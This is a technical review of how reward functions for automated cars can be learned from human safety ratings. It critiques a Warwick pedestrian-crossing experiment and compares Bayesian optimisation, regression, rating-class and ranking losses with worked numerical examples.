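The table shows one term when the car is doing half as well as it could (r = 0.5). The last column uses exponents of 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2 and 4 instead. These exponents are only a guess, but they fit most of what Fox and Ludvig write about the shape of their curves, including that 0 gives the basic reward.

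| Score | Parameter | Term as printed | Term with the guessed exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 or −2 | −2 | 3 | −0.16 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.29 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| +1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| +2 or +3 | 2 | −0.75 | −0.94 |

In both columns the term falls as the score rises, the opposite of what Fox and Ludvig describe. Fixing the zero doesn't change this, because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a larger exponent always gives a smaller result.

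The negative parameters are worse because, as printed, they make each term reward the behaviour it should penalise. A car that keeps going straight gets 0 from the heading term, but with a steering parameter of −2, a car that turns 45 degrees gets 0.31 and one that makes a U-turn gets 3. If a student rated the steering as very unsafe, the car would then be trained to spin. With a position parameter of −2, a car still far from its destination, with a distance term of 0.1, gets 99 points per step, while a car that has arrived gets 0.

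The base car probably wasn't trained this way. With all three parameters at 0, the printed formula gives the same reward for every move, but Fox and Ludvig report that the base car learned the route much faster than a second car trained on a fixed reward per step. They must have trained the base car on the basic reward, but it's unclear what they used for the variants. Many of the cars in the experiment wandered and turned erratically, as you would expect from the printed formula, but they were also only partly trained, which would explain the wandering just as well. The training code would show which reward the variants were trained on. Fox and Ludvig made the anonymised data public on the Open Science Framework, a research data repository, but it would help only if the files show how cars with different parameters moved.

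Fox and Ludvig also describe the bonus for arriving in two conflicting ways. In one passage, it brings the total reward to exactly 0 for any car that arrives. In the next, only a car that takes the ideal route ends with 0. Under the first version, the three exponents would not affect which of two successful drives the training favours. The second version makes more sense and is probably the one they used.

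### A score without a direction

A larger problem remains even with a corrected formula, because people can give the same rating for opposite reasons. Two pedestrians might meet the same car and both rate its speed −2, one because it seemed alarmingly fast and the other because it approached the crossing so slowly that they couldn't tell whether it was about to stop. The formula would then choose the same reward parameters for both.

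The exponent determines which car that is. The car can move 1, 2 or 3 pixels per step, and under the basic reward it gets 0.67 less per step for moving at 1 pixel than for moving at full speed. With the guessed exponents from the table, this gap rises to 0.99 for an exponent of 4 and falls to 0.24 for an exponent of 1/4. A low speed score therefore gives the car less incentive to move fast. The first pedestrian gets roughly what they wanted, but the second gets a car that may crawl even more. The printed formula has the same effect more crudely, since it would give the car 8 points per step for moving at 1 pixel and none for moving at 3.

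Steering is different because a low score does indicate which way the car should change. Hardly anyone would call a car unsafe for steering too steadily. But the rule moves the parameter the wrong way. The base car's penalty for a 45-degree turn is 0.125. After a very low steering score, with an exponent of 1/4, the penalty falls to only 0.03, and after a high score it rises to 0.41. The student who complained about wobbling therefore gets a car that is penalised less for wobbling. The same happens with position, if a low score means that the car strayed from its route. Reversing the sign of the parameter would fix both terms, but the two pedestrians who disagree about speed would still get the same car.

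Fox and Ludvig treat the feedback as a random process in which no single rating explains much, and they don't claim to model how a person arrives at a score. They call the feedback very noisy, especially about what participants meant by it. A high score is meant to reinforce what the car already does, and a low one to loosen the reward so that the car tries something else. The student is then effectively searching a grid of 125 cars, and what matters is whether the cars improve over many trials.

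This is a fair defence of searching, because a search can work without identifying why a car scored badly. It can simply try another. But it has to keep track of which cars scored well and return to them, and the rule does neither. A student may meet an excellent car on the fourth trial and never see it again. Researchers could still search the data afterwards. Excluding the first trial of each block of ten and the trials with special cars, the data contain nearly 5,000 sets of scores from 124 students, or about 40 for each of the 125 cars if they were spread evenly. Ranking the cars by those scores would show which reward function pedestrians found safest, without any assumption about directions. Fox and Ludvig set out to identify the parameters that people favoured, but they don't report them. They also caution that scores from different participants are not necessarily comparable, which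 would complicate the ranking.

Another solution is to ask a question whose answer shows which way the car's behaviour should change, such as a rating of its speed from "much too slow" to "much too fast", with "about right" in the middle. The two pedestrians would then give opposite answers and get cars that drive differently. Because these ratings would describe speed rather than safety, the safety question would have to stay as well.

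People can also explain their feedback in words. *QuickLAP*, by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, combines what people say to a robot with the physical corrections they make to its movement. A push on a steering wheel shows precisely how the person wants the movement to change, but leaves the reason ambiguous. The words help to show which feature of the reward the person cares about, and the method treats them as uncertain evidence of what the person prefers. A score of −2 needs explanation even more than a push does, because it doesn't indicate a direction. Pedestrians can give this kind of explanation too, for example by saying "too fast", even though they can't push the steering wheel.

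### 124 students, 50 crossings

The experiment tested whether enough of the rule's guesses suited enough people for it to work in practice. Fox and Ludvig recruited 124 Warwick students, who took part for course credit in sessions of up to 30 minutes. They sat at separate computers and were asked not to talk. Each student used the keyboard to move a pedestrian across the road 50 times, and each encounter lasted 10 to 25 seconds. After each encounter, the student rated the safety of the car's speed, position and steering, and judged how likely it was that a computer was driving. This gave 150 safety scores per student and 18,600 in all.

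The 50 trials came in five blocks of ten. Each block started with the base car, and after that the student's own scores determined which car they saw. On the seventh trial of each block, they instead saw a car driven either by one of the researchers or by the policy trained on a fixed reward per step. The students had no advance information about the task, and Fox and Ludvig did not tell them that their scores determined which adjusted cars they saw.

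The researchers also gave the car one of eight colours at random, in case people thought of red cars as sporty and riskier, but colour made no difference to the ratings. People's behaviour did not visibly match their scores either. Those who rated the car as safe did not walk more confidently, and Fox and Ludvig found no sign of pedestrians exploiting the car. Many students stopped and lingered, apparently to watch what the car would do. A student who watches from the kerb is rating a different encounter from one who walks in front of the car, so the two may score the same policy differently.

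Speed scores had a median of 0 from the start and stayed there. Position and steering both started at −1 and improved after the very first trial. To measure progress, Fox and Ludvig averaged each student's three scores. The medians of those averages were:

| Drives | Median score |
|---|---|
| First trial | −1.33 |
| Tenth trial | −0.66 |
| Car trained on a fixed reward | −0.33 |
| All computer-driven cars | −0.67 |
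| Researcher-driven cars | 1.67 |

The rise from −1.33 to −0.66 is statistically significant (p = 0.00465). The sum of the three scores went from about −4 to about −2, so a typical student raised two of the three scores by one point. The average score was still on the unsafe side of the scale. Scores rose significantly from the first trial to the last in the first two blocks, but not in the other three.

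### What caused the improvement

Fox and Ludvig conclude that the feedback mechanism quickly improved the cars, and they suggest that the gains may have stopped because the cars were approaching the best that the 125 settings could offer. That explanation doesn't fit the design, because every block starts from the same base car and no improvement to the car carries over. If the students' scores were guiding the choice towards better cars, every block should show the same gain, but only two did. The students, however, were the same throughout. By the start of the third block they had encountered the base car and its variants 18 times and may have stopped expecting much, a possibility Fox and Ludvig also mention.

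Extra training would be a simpler explanation for the first jump. All the variants continued training from where the base car stopped, so any car the rule chose may have had more practice than the car that opened the block. If the base car got no extra training before the experiment, almost any change, even a random one, would have been an improvement. That would explain why the improvement came immediately after the first trial, and why it came in position and steering, which improve as a car learns to find its way. It would also explain how steering scores could improve after a rule that seems to move the steering parameter the wrong way.

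A control group would have separated these explanations. Half of the students could have met cars drawn at random from the 125, with everything else the same. If their scores had risen just as much, the feedback would have contributed nothing to the rise. A stricter control would give each control student the sequence of cars produced by another student's scores, so that both met the same cars but only one had influenced the selection. Fox and Ludvig suggest a comparison with people who only watch the car, which would test the value of taking part but not of the rule.

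The fixed-reward car comes closest to such a control, and the comparison does not favour the rule. Its reward was not adjusted from ratings, yet its median of −0.33 is higher than the −0.66 that the adjusted cars reached by the end of the first block. Fox and Ludvig report a significant difference between the two kinds of car (Z = −4.27, p = 0.00002), but in the next sentence they say that participants saw no discernible difference.

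The paper reports the same Z and p for a second comparison, between researcher-driven and computer-driven cars, so one of the two results must be a copying error. A further test of the second comparison gives Z = 20, which is about right for a gap of 2.3 points among 124 people, so the −4.27 probably belongs to the comparison with the fixed-reward car. Z was also negative in the test of the first ten trials, where scores went up. If the sign means the same thing here, students rated the adjusted cars below the one that had learned from a flat reward. The sign alone is weak evidence, but the medians differ in the same direction.

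Most of the cars also drove poorly. Fox and Ludvig deliberately stopped training before the policies had settled. Many cars got close to the destination and then drifted upwards and back to the middle. Adjusted cars travelling from right to left typically covered about three-quarters of the route before their movements began to look random. When a car loses its way, its score depends far more on the unfinished training than on whether an exponent was 1 or 2. For reasons Fox and Ludvig don't know, about three-quarters of all trajectories ran from left to right, although the program was supposed to pick the direction at random.

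Students gave very low speed scores to cars that did not head for their destination, and very high ones to cars that hardly left the direct path. They seem to have rated the whole drive rather than its speed. The rule then changed the speed term in response to a complaint about navigation. Separate scores were supposed to show the developer which term needs attention, but this only works if students judge speed separately from the rest of the drive, and here they did not.

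The most solid result is that students rated the researcher-driven cars much better than the others, and it does not depend on the parameter rule. They gave these drives a median of 1 for speed and 2 for both position and steering. Students could clearly tell good driving from bad in this simulator, even on a cartoon street and with only two labels on the scale. When asked whether a person or a computer was driving, many chose a computer for the best drives, while a distinct group believed that only a person could drive that well.

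### Searching for the highest score

A developer can use ratings to choose parameters by treating each rating as a measurement, even though it doesn't show which way to change them. Each setting of the parameters has some score that a given person would give it, and the developer looks for the setting with the highest score. Bayesian optimisation is a common tool for this when ratings are hard to collect. After each rating, a statistical model predicts the scores of all the untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is. The program then picks a setting whose predicted score is high, or uncertain enough that the true score could be high.

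For the two pedestrians who both gave −2 for speed, the program might try a slower car next. If the first rates it +1 and the second −3, the program then searches among slower cars for the first and faster cars for the second. It finds the direction by comparing each person's scores at two speeds, so neither score has to show the direction on its own.

The usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings get similar scores. Its prediction μ for a new setting x, and the uncertainty σ around it, are

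$$\mu(x) = k^{\top} K^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k^{\top} K^{-1} k$$

The list y holds the ratings so far. K holds the similarity between every pair of rated settings, with the variance of the rating noise added along its diagonal, and k holds the similarities between the new setting and the rated ones.

Suppose there is one parameter, with the five values from −2 to 2, and a pedestrian has given −1 to the car at 0 and +1 to the car at 1. Let similarity fall off with distance d as exp(−d²/2), and let the rater's scores vary by about half a point for the same drive. These numbers are invented, but the predictions follow from the formulas:

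| Parameter | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.19 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| −1 | −0.73 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0 | −0.61 | 0.43 | −0.18 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 1.56 |

One common way to choose what to try next is to add the uncertainty to the prediction, which here picks the car at 2. The car at 1 got a +1, but the model predicts only 0.61 for it because it treats a single rating as partly luck. The car at −2 comes third, ahead of two cars with better evidence, because so little is known about it. If the car at 2 turns out badly, the program can return to the car at 1, which the Warwick rule does not allow.

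*Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) brought ratings into this framework for robots. An expert watched a robot try to grasp an object and gave the attempt a number, which the method treats as the true reward plus random noise. The researchers accept that people are better at relative than at absolute judgements, but point out that a comparison yields only one bit of information. They cite a review of experiments which found that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when they judge a single quality, equivalent to telling apart 3 to 15 levels. A seven-point scale can carry at most 2.8 bits, and the five bands at Warwick reduce that maximum to 2.3.

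Daniel and colleagues also use the noise in the ratings to decide when to stop asking for more. Their robot requests a rating only if the model's uncertainty, divided by the typical size of the rating noise, exceeds a threshold. In the example above, that ratio is about 1.6 for the car at 2 and 0.9 for the car at 1. With a threshold of 1, the system would ask the pedestrian to rate the car at 2 but not to rate the car at 1 again, since one more noisy score would add little. A follow-up paper, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015), added a new way of choosing which attempts to show the expert and tested it on a real robot that had to swing up a pendulum.

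The closest recent work on driving style uses comparisons instead of scores. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) tunes the weights in the cost function of a car's trajectory planner to suit one passenger. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed. Because the planner works out the best path under this function while driving, new weights can take effect without retraining, and nobody has to prepare 125 cars in advance. To speed up the search, the method also uses a rough model of human choices, built from recordings of human drivers. This search clearly beat one that used the passenger's comparisons alone, and it needed 20 to 30 simulated drives, or 10 to 15 comparisons.

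That budget would fit easily into the Warwick session, where each student rated about 40 cars chosen using their scores. But the budget comes from a study in which the passenger was a program with a fixed, known preference, so fatigue and changes of mind didn't affect its ratings. Real students' scores drift as they get used to the cars, and the model would have to allow for this. The drift could be measured from the scores for the base car, which Fox and Ludvig repeated in every block.

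Ratings from real people have already guided such searches for other parts of a car. Colley, Keskar and colleagues (2025) tuned the external display that tells pedestrians an automated car will stop, in *Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization*. People rated each design in a scene with a pedestrian crossing for qualities such as trust, safety and mental demand, and the program used the ratings to propose the next design. Jansen and Colley (2025) did the same for the information a car shows its passengers, with a system called OptiCarVis. In their study with 117 people, the tuned designs significantly improved trust, acceptance, perceived safety and predictability without adding to mental load.

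These results are encouraging for driving parameters, though displays are an easier case. A display looks the same to everyone who sees it, but people can judge a new set of driving parameters only through an encounter, which also depends on what the pedestrian does. This adds noise to every measurement, so the search needs more measurements.

Searching over parameters also wastes some of the information in each rating. If a car with one setting stops 2 metres from a pedestrian and gets a 3, the model learns about that setting and its neighbours but not about stopping at 2 metres, so a very different setting that produces the same stop needs its own rating. Daniel and colleagues therefore modelled reward as a function of each attempt's outcome, described by a few measured features, instead of the robot's control settings. The robot could then estimate the reward of unrated attempts and ask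 the expert only occasionally, whereas a direct search over control settings needs a rating for every attempt. The reward it learned while grasping a box also worked when it had to learn to grasp a pestle.

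## Fitting a reward model to ratings

Daniel and colleagues' robot learned to predict scores from a few measured features of each attempt, and the researchers had to choose those features. A reward model works from more basic data. Its neural network takes the state and action at one step and outputs a reward, r̂(s, a). People mostly rate whole clips, so the program adds up the predicted rewards over a clip σ of k steps, and training adjusts the network until these predicted returns account for the ratings:

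$$\hat R(\sigma) = \hat r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma\,\hat r(s_2, a_2) + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\,\hat r(s_k, a_k)$$

Here γ is the discount factor. Raters don't score individual steps, so the network has to infer which steps raised or lowered the score by comparing many clips. For example, it could learn to penalise creeping forward at a crossing if cars that creep consistently get lower ratings than cars that wait.

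### Regression on the score

The simplest method treats the rating c as a measurement of the return, and minimises the squared difference between the two:

$$L = \sum_{\sigma} \left(\hat R(\sigma) - c(\sigma)\right)^2$$

Fitting a reward model to reproduce the ratings as numbers assumes that the steps of the scale are equal. Suppose a rater gives 0 to a crash at the junction, 1 to a car that stays parked and 2 to a safe crossing, meaning only that a crash is worse than waiting and waiting is worse than crossing safely. If the model reproduces these scores exactly, a car that crosses safely with probability p and otherwise crashes earns 2p on average, which is more than the 1 for staying parked whenever p is above 0.5. The hand-written formula of Isele and colleagues looked reckless because it favoured crossing even when about one attempt in six ended in a crash, and this reward favours crossing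 even when almost one in two does.

Clips of different lengths also cause problems when the model fits ratings to total reward. If a 10-second drive and a 20-second drive both get 6 out of 7, the model has to give the longer one about half as much reward per step. Fitting ratings to the average reward per step avoids this, but the choice is unnecessary if all the clips are the same length.

### Two early driving models

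Labelling single moments as good or bad removes both problems, because a scale with two points has only one step. *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator* (Hilleli and El-Yaniv, 2016) did this for a car in the racing game *Assetto Corsa*. An instructor labelled about 30,000 frames, roughly an hour of driving, giving a frame 1 if the car was in the second lane from the right on a four-lane road and −1 otherwise. A network trained with the squared-error loss then agreed with the instructor on 97% of held-out test frames. Training on only a fifth of the frames reduced agreement to 66%, and the car that learned from this weaker reward model drove worse.

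Hilleli and El-Yaniv could not read the game's internal state, so they scored the driving with their own reward network. Any mistake in the network would have misdirected the car's training and also raised its score. A car parked in the correct lane would have earned the maximum reward on every frame. The researchers prevented this by fixing the speed at 50 km/h and restarting the game whenever the car stopped, so the learned reward did not need to penalise parking. The road also had no other vehicles.

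*Deep TAMER* (2017) applies the same kind of regression to scores that a person gives while watching a program act. It compares each score with the prediction for each moment separately, and it reuses every score many times, which helps when feedback is sparse.

Beck, Papakipos and Littman (2019), in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, collected finer feedback. A person drove a simulated car for an hour, keeping to the lane for 20 minutes and deliberately swerving or drifting to one side for the other 40. A critic watched and turned a steering wheel whenever the car should have steered differently. The program scaled this correction c to lie between −1 and 1. If the critic turned the same way as the car, or barely turned, the score was 1 − |c|, and otherwise it was −|c|. A correction of 0.3 therefore gave 0.7 to a car that should have turned more sharply, and −0.3 to a car turning the wrong way.

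Beck and colleagues mainly used these scores as weights for imitation, so that the car copied actions with high scores and avoided actions with negative ones. After tuning, this car lasted over 1.5 times as long before crashing or leaving the road as one that only imitated good driving. They also trained a model to predict the score of each steering angle for a camera image, then picked the angle with the best predicted score from a list. This did worse than weighted imitation in a first comparison, but even the best method there lasted only a few seconds, and they did not go on to tune the model.

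The model failed because its predictions depended mostly on the image and hardly on the steering angle, so it could not choose between angles. When the car is in a bad position, nearly every moment gets a bad score, except the instant when it starts to correct itself. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's network ignored the action completely, but their car was trained with reinforcement learning, which accounts for later rewards, so it could learn that steering towards the lane leads to better frames.

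### From ratings to classes

*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* treats a rating as a class instead of a number, which avoids assuming that the steps between ratings are equal. Training repeats four stages.

First, the program rescales the predicted returns of all the rated clips so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$x(\sigma) = \frac{\hat R(\sigma) - \min \hat R}{\max \hat R - \min \hat R}$$

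It then divides the range from 0 to 1 into one band per class, choosing the boundaries so that each band contains as many clips as the rater put in that class. If the rater called one clip bad, the lowest boundary goes halfway between the lowest and second-lowest returns. A stricter rater therefore gets a wider bad band and a narrower good band.

In the third stage, the program turns each return into a probability for every class i, whose band runs from b_i to b_{i+1}:

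$$Q_\sigma(i) = \frac{e^{-k(x - b_i)(x - b_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j} e^{-k(x - b_j)(x - b_{j+1})}}$$

The exponent is positive only when x lies inside the band, so the class for that band gets the highest probability. In this formula, k represents how consistent the rater is, not the length of the clip. A larger k concentrates more of the probability on the class whose band contains x.

Finally, the cross-entropy loss adds up −log Q for the class that the rater actually chose, and training changes the network to reduce it.

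The table shows one round for six invented drives and three classes, with k = 30. The rater called one drive bad, two ok and three good, which puts the boundaries at 0.15 and 0.6.

| Drive | Rating | Predicted return | Rescaled | P(bad) | P(ok) | P(good) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian | bad | −4 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Brakes late, stops just short | ok | −1 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
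| Creeps forward while people cross | ok | 3 | 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 2.63 |
| Waits for a slow walker | good | 1 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 2.63 |
| Slows early, stops gently | good | 4 | 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Drives through on a clear road | good | 6 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The network seems to give too much reward for progress, so it overrates creeping and underrates waiting. These two drives account for nearly all of the total loss of 5.39. Training will lower the creeping car's return and raise the waiting car's. If the two returns swap, the total loss drops to 0.29.

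### Why clips in a class bunch together

After that swap, every drive is in the right band, but the loss can still fall. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* says that the probability of a class peaks when the return lies in the middle of its band. This is roughly right for the inner classes but wrong for the highest and lowest. In the table, the gentle stop is exactly in the middle of the good band, yet the drive on the clear road, at the very edge, has a higher probability of being good. Multiplying out the exponent shows why:

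$$-k(x - b_i)(x - b_{i+1}) = -kx^2 + k(b_i + b_{i+1})\,x - k\,b_i b_{i+1}$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the division. The rest grows fastest with x for the highest class, so raising the return of a good clip always lowers its loss, and lowering the return of a bad clip does too.

As a result, clips in the same class end up close together. If the network gives the collision 0, both ok drives 0.5 and all three good drives 1, the total loss falls from 0.29 to 0.03. The network then scores the gentle stop the same as the other good drives, even though the rater may well have preferred one of them.

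Kharyal and colleagues prove that a rater's true reward function may not minimise this loss, even if the rater never makes a mistake. Their counterexample is a rater whose true returns all lie slightly above the middle of their bands. The proof relies on the claim about the middle, which is false for the outer classes, but the conclusion still holds because clips bunch together in those classes too.

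Bunching also makes the steps between classes equal again. With one class each for crashing, staying parked and crossing safely, the fitted returns are 0, about 0.5 and 1. The car should again set off if its chance of crossing safely is slightly more than half.

### Variants from 2025

This version of the cross-entropy loss takes the order of the ratings into account, because the bands lie in order along the return. With the boundaries from the table, a drive that the rater called good adds 2.6 to the loss if its rescaled return is 0.5, 7.7 if it is 0.3 and 18.1 if it is 0. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, criticise cross-entropy for penalising every wrong class alike, when a clip rated 3 should be closer to 4 than to 1, which is a fair criticism of cross-entropy in general but not of this version.

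Their remedy is to add a regression term, and let the network learn how much weight to give each of the two losses. Instead of regressing on the rating itself, they use a logarithm:

$$R_{\text{target}} = \log\left(1 + \alpha \sum_t y\right)$$

At least as written, the formula's sum repeats the rating y for every step of the clip. With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, and clips of 50 steps, the targets for classes 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 3.26 and 3.93. The gap between classes 0 and 1 is now nearly five times the gap between classes 1 and 2. For the car at the junction, this raises the break-even success rate from 50% to 83%, much as the hand-written formula does. With clips of 10 steps, it would be 75%. Clip length would then partly determine how much risk the car should take, which surely no one intended.

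Wu and colleagues tested the combined loss on six simulated control tasks, with two to six classes, 2,000 ratings and ten runs for each setting. The combined loss consistently beat the original method, and with a suitable number of classes it also beat training on the tasks' own rewards. A program gave all the ratings, so the experiments don't show whether the logarithm suits the way people use a scale.

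Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, varied the settings of the original method, again with ratings from a program. They also tried a new probability formula based on the squared distance from the middle of each band. The x² term cancels here too, and the new formula differs from the old one only by a factor of e^{kw²/4} for each class, where w is the width of its band. At k = 0.1 this factor is at most 1.03, so the two formulas are practically the same. With two classes, a running robot scored 444 with the old formula and 354 with the new one. With six classes, a four-legged robot scored 228 with the old formula and 615 with the new one. Differences this large between near-identical methods must come mostly from chance variation between training runs. The paper's other findings are therefore hard to rely on, such as its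 advice to set k near 1, or a change to the network that raised one robot's score from 130 to almost 300. Rose and colleagues describe the paper as work in progress.

Ratings can also act on the policy directly. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) keeps the learned reward and adds a term meant to push the policy away from clips rated below the top class, most strongly from the worst ones. The printed formula has the wrong sign, because it subtracts a measure of how different the policy is from those clips, so maximising it would make the policy more like them. The code presumably adds this measure instead. In driving, a badly rated clip also includes the traffic around the car, so a policy pushed away from such clips might learn to avoid busy crossings rather than behave well at them.

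### Learning from the order alone

Kharyal and colleagues drop both the bands and the probabilities. Their method, Ranked Return Regression for RL, draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return, with 0 for the lowest, and compares each rank with the class:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(\text{rank}(\sigma_i) - c(\sigma_i)\right)^2$$

In the paper's example, three clips from classes 1, 2 and 0 get the ranks 0, 2 and 1. The first and third are each off by one, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3.

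The six drives in the table allow six such draws, since one drive is bad, two are ok and three are good. Only the draw with both the creeping car and the waiting car is in the wrong order, with a loss of 2/3. Once those two swap places, every draw has a loss of 0 and the loss no longer changes the returns, so the three good drives can keep different returns.

The collision is one drive in six but appears in every draw, which is useful for driving because bad drives are rare and important. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* lists uneven class sizes among its weaknesses. But this oversampling also makes a careless rating in a small class more harmful, and some raters in Kharyal and colleagues' study put only one clip in a class.

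Ordinary ranks don't work for training because a small change in a return usually leaves the rank unchanged, so the ranks don't indicate which way to adjust the network. The researchers use "soft" ranks, which change gradually with the returns. Returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 might get soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 rather than the ordinary ranks of 1, 0 and 2.

The main theorem says that a reward function has zero loss exactly when it puts every pair of clips from different classes in the right order. The paper calls this set of reward functions complete, because it always includes the rater's true one, and minimal, because no other loss could shrink it without further assumptions. The theorem assumes that:

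- the rater makes no mistakes, so that each class covers its own range of true returns
- the network can represent the true reward
- the soft ranks equal the ordinary ones

The second assumption fails if raters mark a car down for not signalling but the network's input doesn't include the indicator lights. The third assumption conflicts with the reason for using soft ranks, which is that whole-number ranks provide no gradient for training. A second theorem therefore allows small errors in the soft ranks, up to 0.45 for three classes and 0.35 for seven. The soft ranks in the paper's illustration are off by 0.5 to 0.7, which exceeds both limits.

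The first assumption is the least realistic, and Kharyal and colleagues analyse what happens without it. With noisy ratings, the loss is lowest when a clip's rank equals its average rating, so the method still finds the right order as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. But averages depend on the spacing between the rating numbers. A clip rated 0 half the time and 4 half the time averages 2, so it ranks above a clip always rated 1. If the researchers had numbered the lowest class −3 instead of 0, the first clip would average 0.5 and rank below the second.

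Even perfect ratings of single drives don't show how many safe crossings are worth one crash, so no method can learn this from them without adding an assumption. Regression and the class method add one implicitly. Any returns in the right order satisfy the ranking loss equally well, so with that loss the trade-off depends on the network's starting point and the details of its training. For the car at the junction, Isele and colleagues' formula gives 0.8 for crossing, −1 for staying parked and −10.1 for crashing. Returns of 0.8, −1 and −1.5 have the same order, but with them the car should set off even if it crashes on almost four crossings out of five.

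### How well the trained robots did

Kharyal and colleagues first compared their ranking loss with the class method on ratings from a program that sorted clips by their true return. They trained five reward models with each method on each task, and then a new policy on each model. They then collected 100 ratings per task from each of their eight human raters. They trained five reward models on each person's ratings alone, and one policy on each model. The table gives the average final return on the tasks' own rewards, where higher is better.

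| Ratings from | Task | Ranking loss | Class method | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Robot arm reaching | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 |
| Program | Balancing a double pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 |
| Program | Two-legged runner | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 |
| People | Robot arm reaching | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| People | One-legged hopper | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

The paper reports that, with ratings from the program, the ranking loss led to significantly faster learning or higher returns on every task, with p below 0.03. Its detailed results support this for the pendulum and the runner, which learned faster, but the p-values for the robot arm are 0.040 for the final return and 0.053 for learning speed.

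The results with people are stronger and more relevant here. The design favoured the ranking loss, because the raters chose their own number of classes and the class method gets worse when that number is unsuitable. But raters outside a laboratory would also vary, so the advantage matters in practice. Ratings from people worked only slightly less well than ratings from the program.

The ranking loss was also less sensitive to labelling mistakes. In one test on the pendulum, the researchers moved a share of the clips into a neighbouring class. The ranking loss did about as well with 80% of the clips moved as the class method did with 10%.

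In further tests, a program rated clips while the robots were learning, and the researchers compared the ranking loss with the class method and three preference methods. They report that the ranking loss gave a higher final return than every rival on four of six tasks and faster learning on three. The walking robot scored 737 with the ranking loss and 627 with the best preference method. With five runs each and standard deviations of 173 and 199, that gap could easily be due to chance, but the paper gives p = 0.005. That value would fit about 50 measurements per method, so the test probably treated repeated measurements from the same run as independent. For learning speed, the ranking loss passes the researchers' own threshold against all four rivals on only one task, in which a humanoid has to stand up. The figures there are 537 for the ranking loss and at most 30 for the others. The program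 also began by sorting the walking robot's clips into 16 classes, more than any person in the study used.

The evidence from human raters for the class method is weaker. In the user study for *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, one of the seven people who trained the runner ended with a reward below −10, while the other runs usually ended above 20. Ratings clearly beat preferences among the three best participants for each task, but this is a weak result because the paper picked those participants afterwards. Six people trained the hopper to do a backflip, for which no hand-written reward existed. Both ratings and preferences produced a backflip. The researchers found the one from ratings closer to what they had in mind, but they judged this themselves from the best videos.

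### Learned driving rewards since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fitted a reward model to people's ratings of driving. Researchers have trained driving reward models on other sources instead. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes IRL-VLA, a system that learns its reward from rule-based scores. *DriveReward* also takes most of its labels from rules, but uses a vision-language model to judge whether a drive is legal. Running a red light gets 0, crossing a solid line gets 0.5 and everything else gets 1. A car that crosses a solid line to avoid a child would therefore get 0.5. The reward model matches these legality labels 98% of the time and the collision labels 81% of the time, but neither figure measures its agreement with people.

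Reward models that learn from human judgements of driving usually learn from comparisons, not scores. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) trains one reward model on people's brain signals and compares it with another trained on their choices between side-by-side clips. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions an earlier lane-change reward model that also learned from pairs. *DriveCritic* first trained its model on 1,100 pairs of trajectories, with people's choices as the correct answers. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* contains human scores, but it uses them to score new trajectories by their closeness to the rated ones, without fitting a reward model.

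The Warwick experiment produced 6,200 rated encounters, which would be a good start if the public files include the positions of the car and the pedestrian. A reward model could then account for the distance between them, which the hand-written reward left out.

### Reward model or reward parameters

Choosing parameters takes far fewer ratings than fitting a reward model. The search for one passenger's planner weights needed 20 to 30 simulated drives. For the robot arm, 100 ratings per person were enough, but the reward model had only a single layer of 10 hidden units. In the tests with ratings from a program, *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* used 1,000 ratings for a walking robot and 2,000 for a four-legged one. At about 13 seconds per 10-second driving clip, 100 ratings take about 22 minutes and 2,000 take over seven hours. One person is unlikely to rate 2,000 clips, so a reward model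 for driving would probably need ratings from many people.

A reward model needs varied clips, including good ones, even if in principle it doesn't need a trusted hand-written formula. In the study with eight raters, the clips came from a robot trained on the task's own hand-written reward. For driving, they could come from human drivers, as they did for Hilleli and El-Yaniv and for Beck and colleagues, or from a policy trained on a rough hand-written reward. Raters would also have to finish before the final training starts. The Warwick students could move on to a new car immediately because the researchers had trained all 125 in advance, but nobody can train a car in advance for every reward model that a set of ratings might produce.

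A developer can find mistakes in three exponents by reading them carefully, but can only test a reward model by its outputs. They can compare its scores for a parked car and a crash, or check whether it ranks drives in the same order as people do, though the ranking check can mislead. In Kharyal and colleagues' tests with the runner, the reward from one preference method ranked trajectories more like the true reward than the reward from the ranking loss did, with 0.88 against 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. Yet the robot scored 464 with the preference method's reward and 748 with the reward from the ranking loss.

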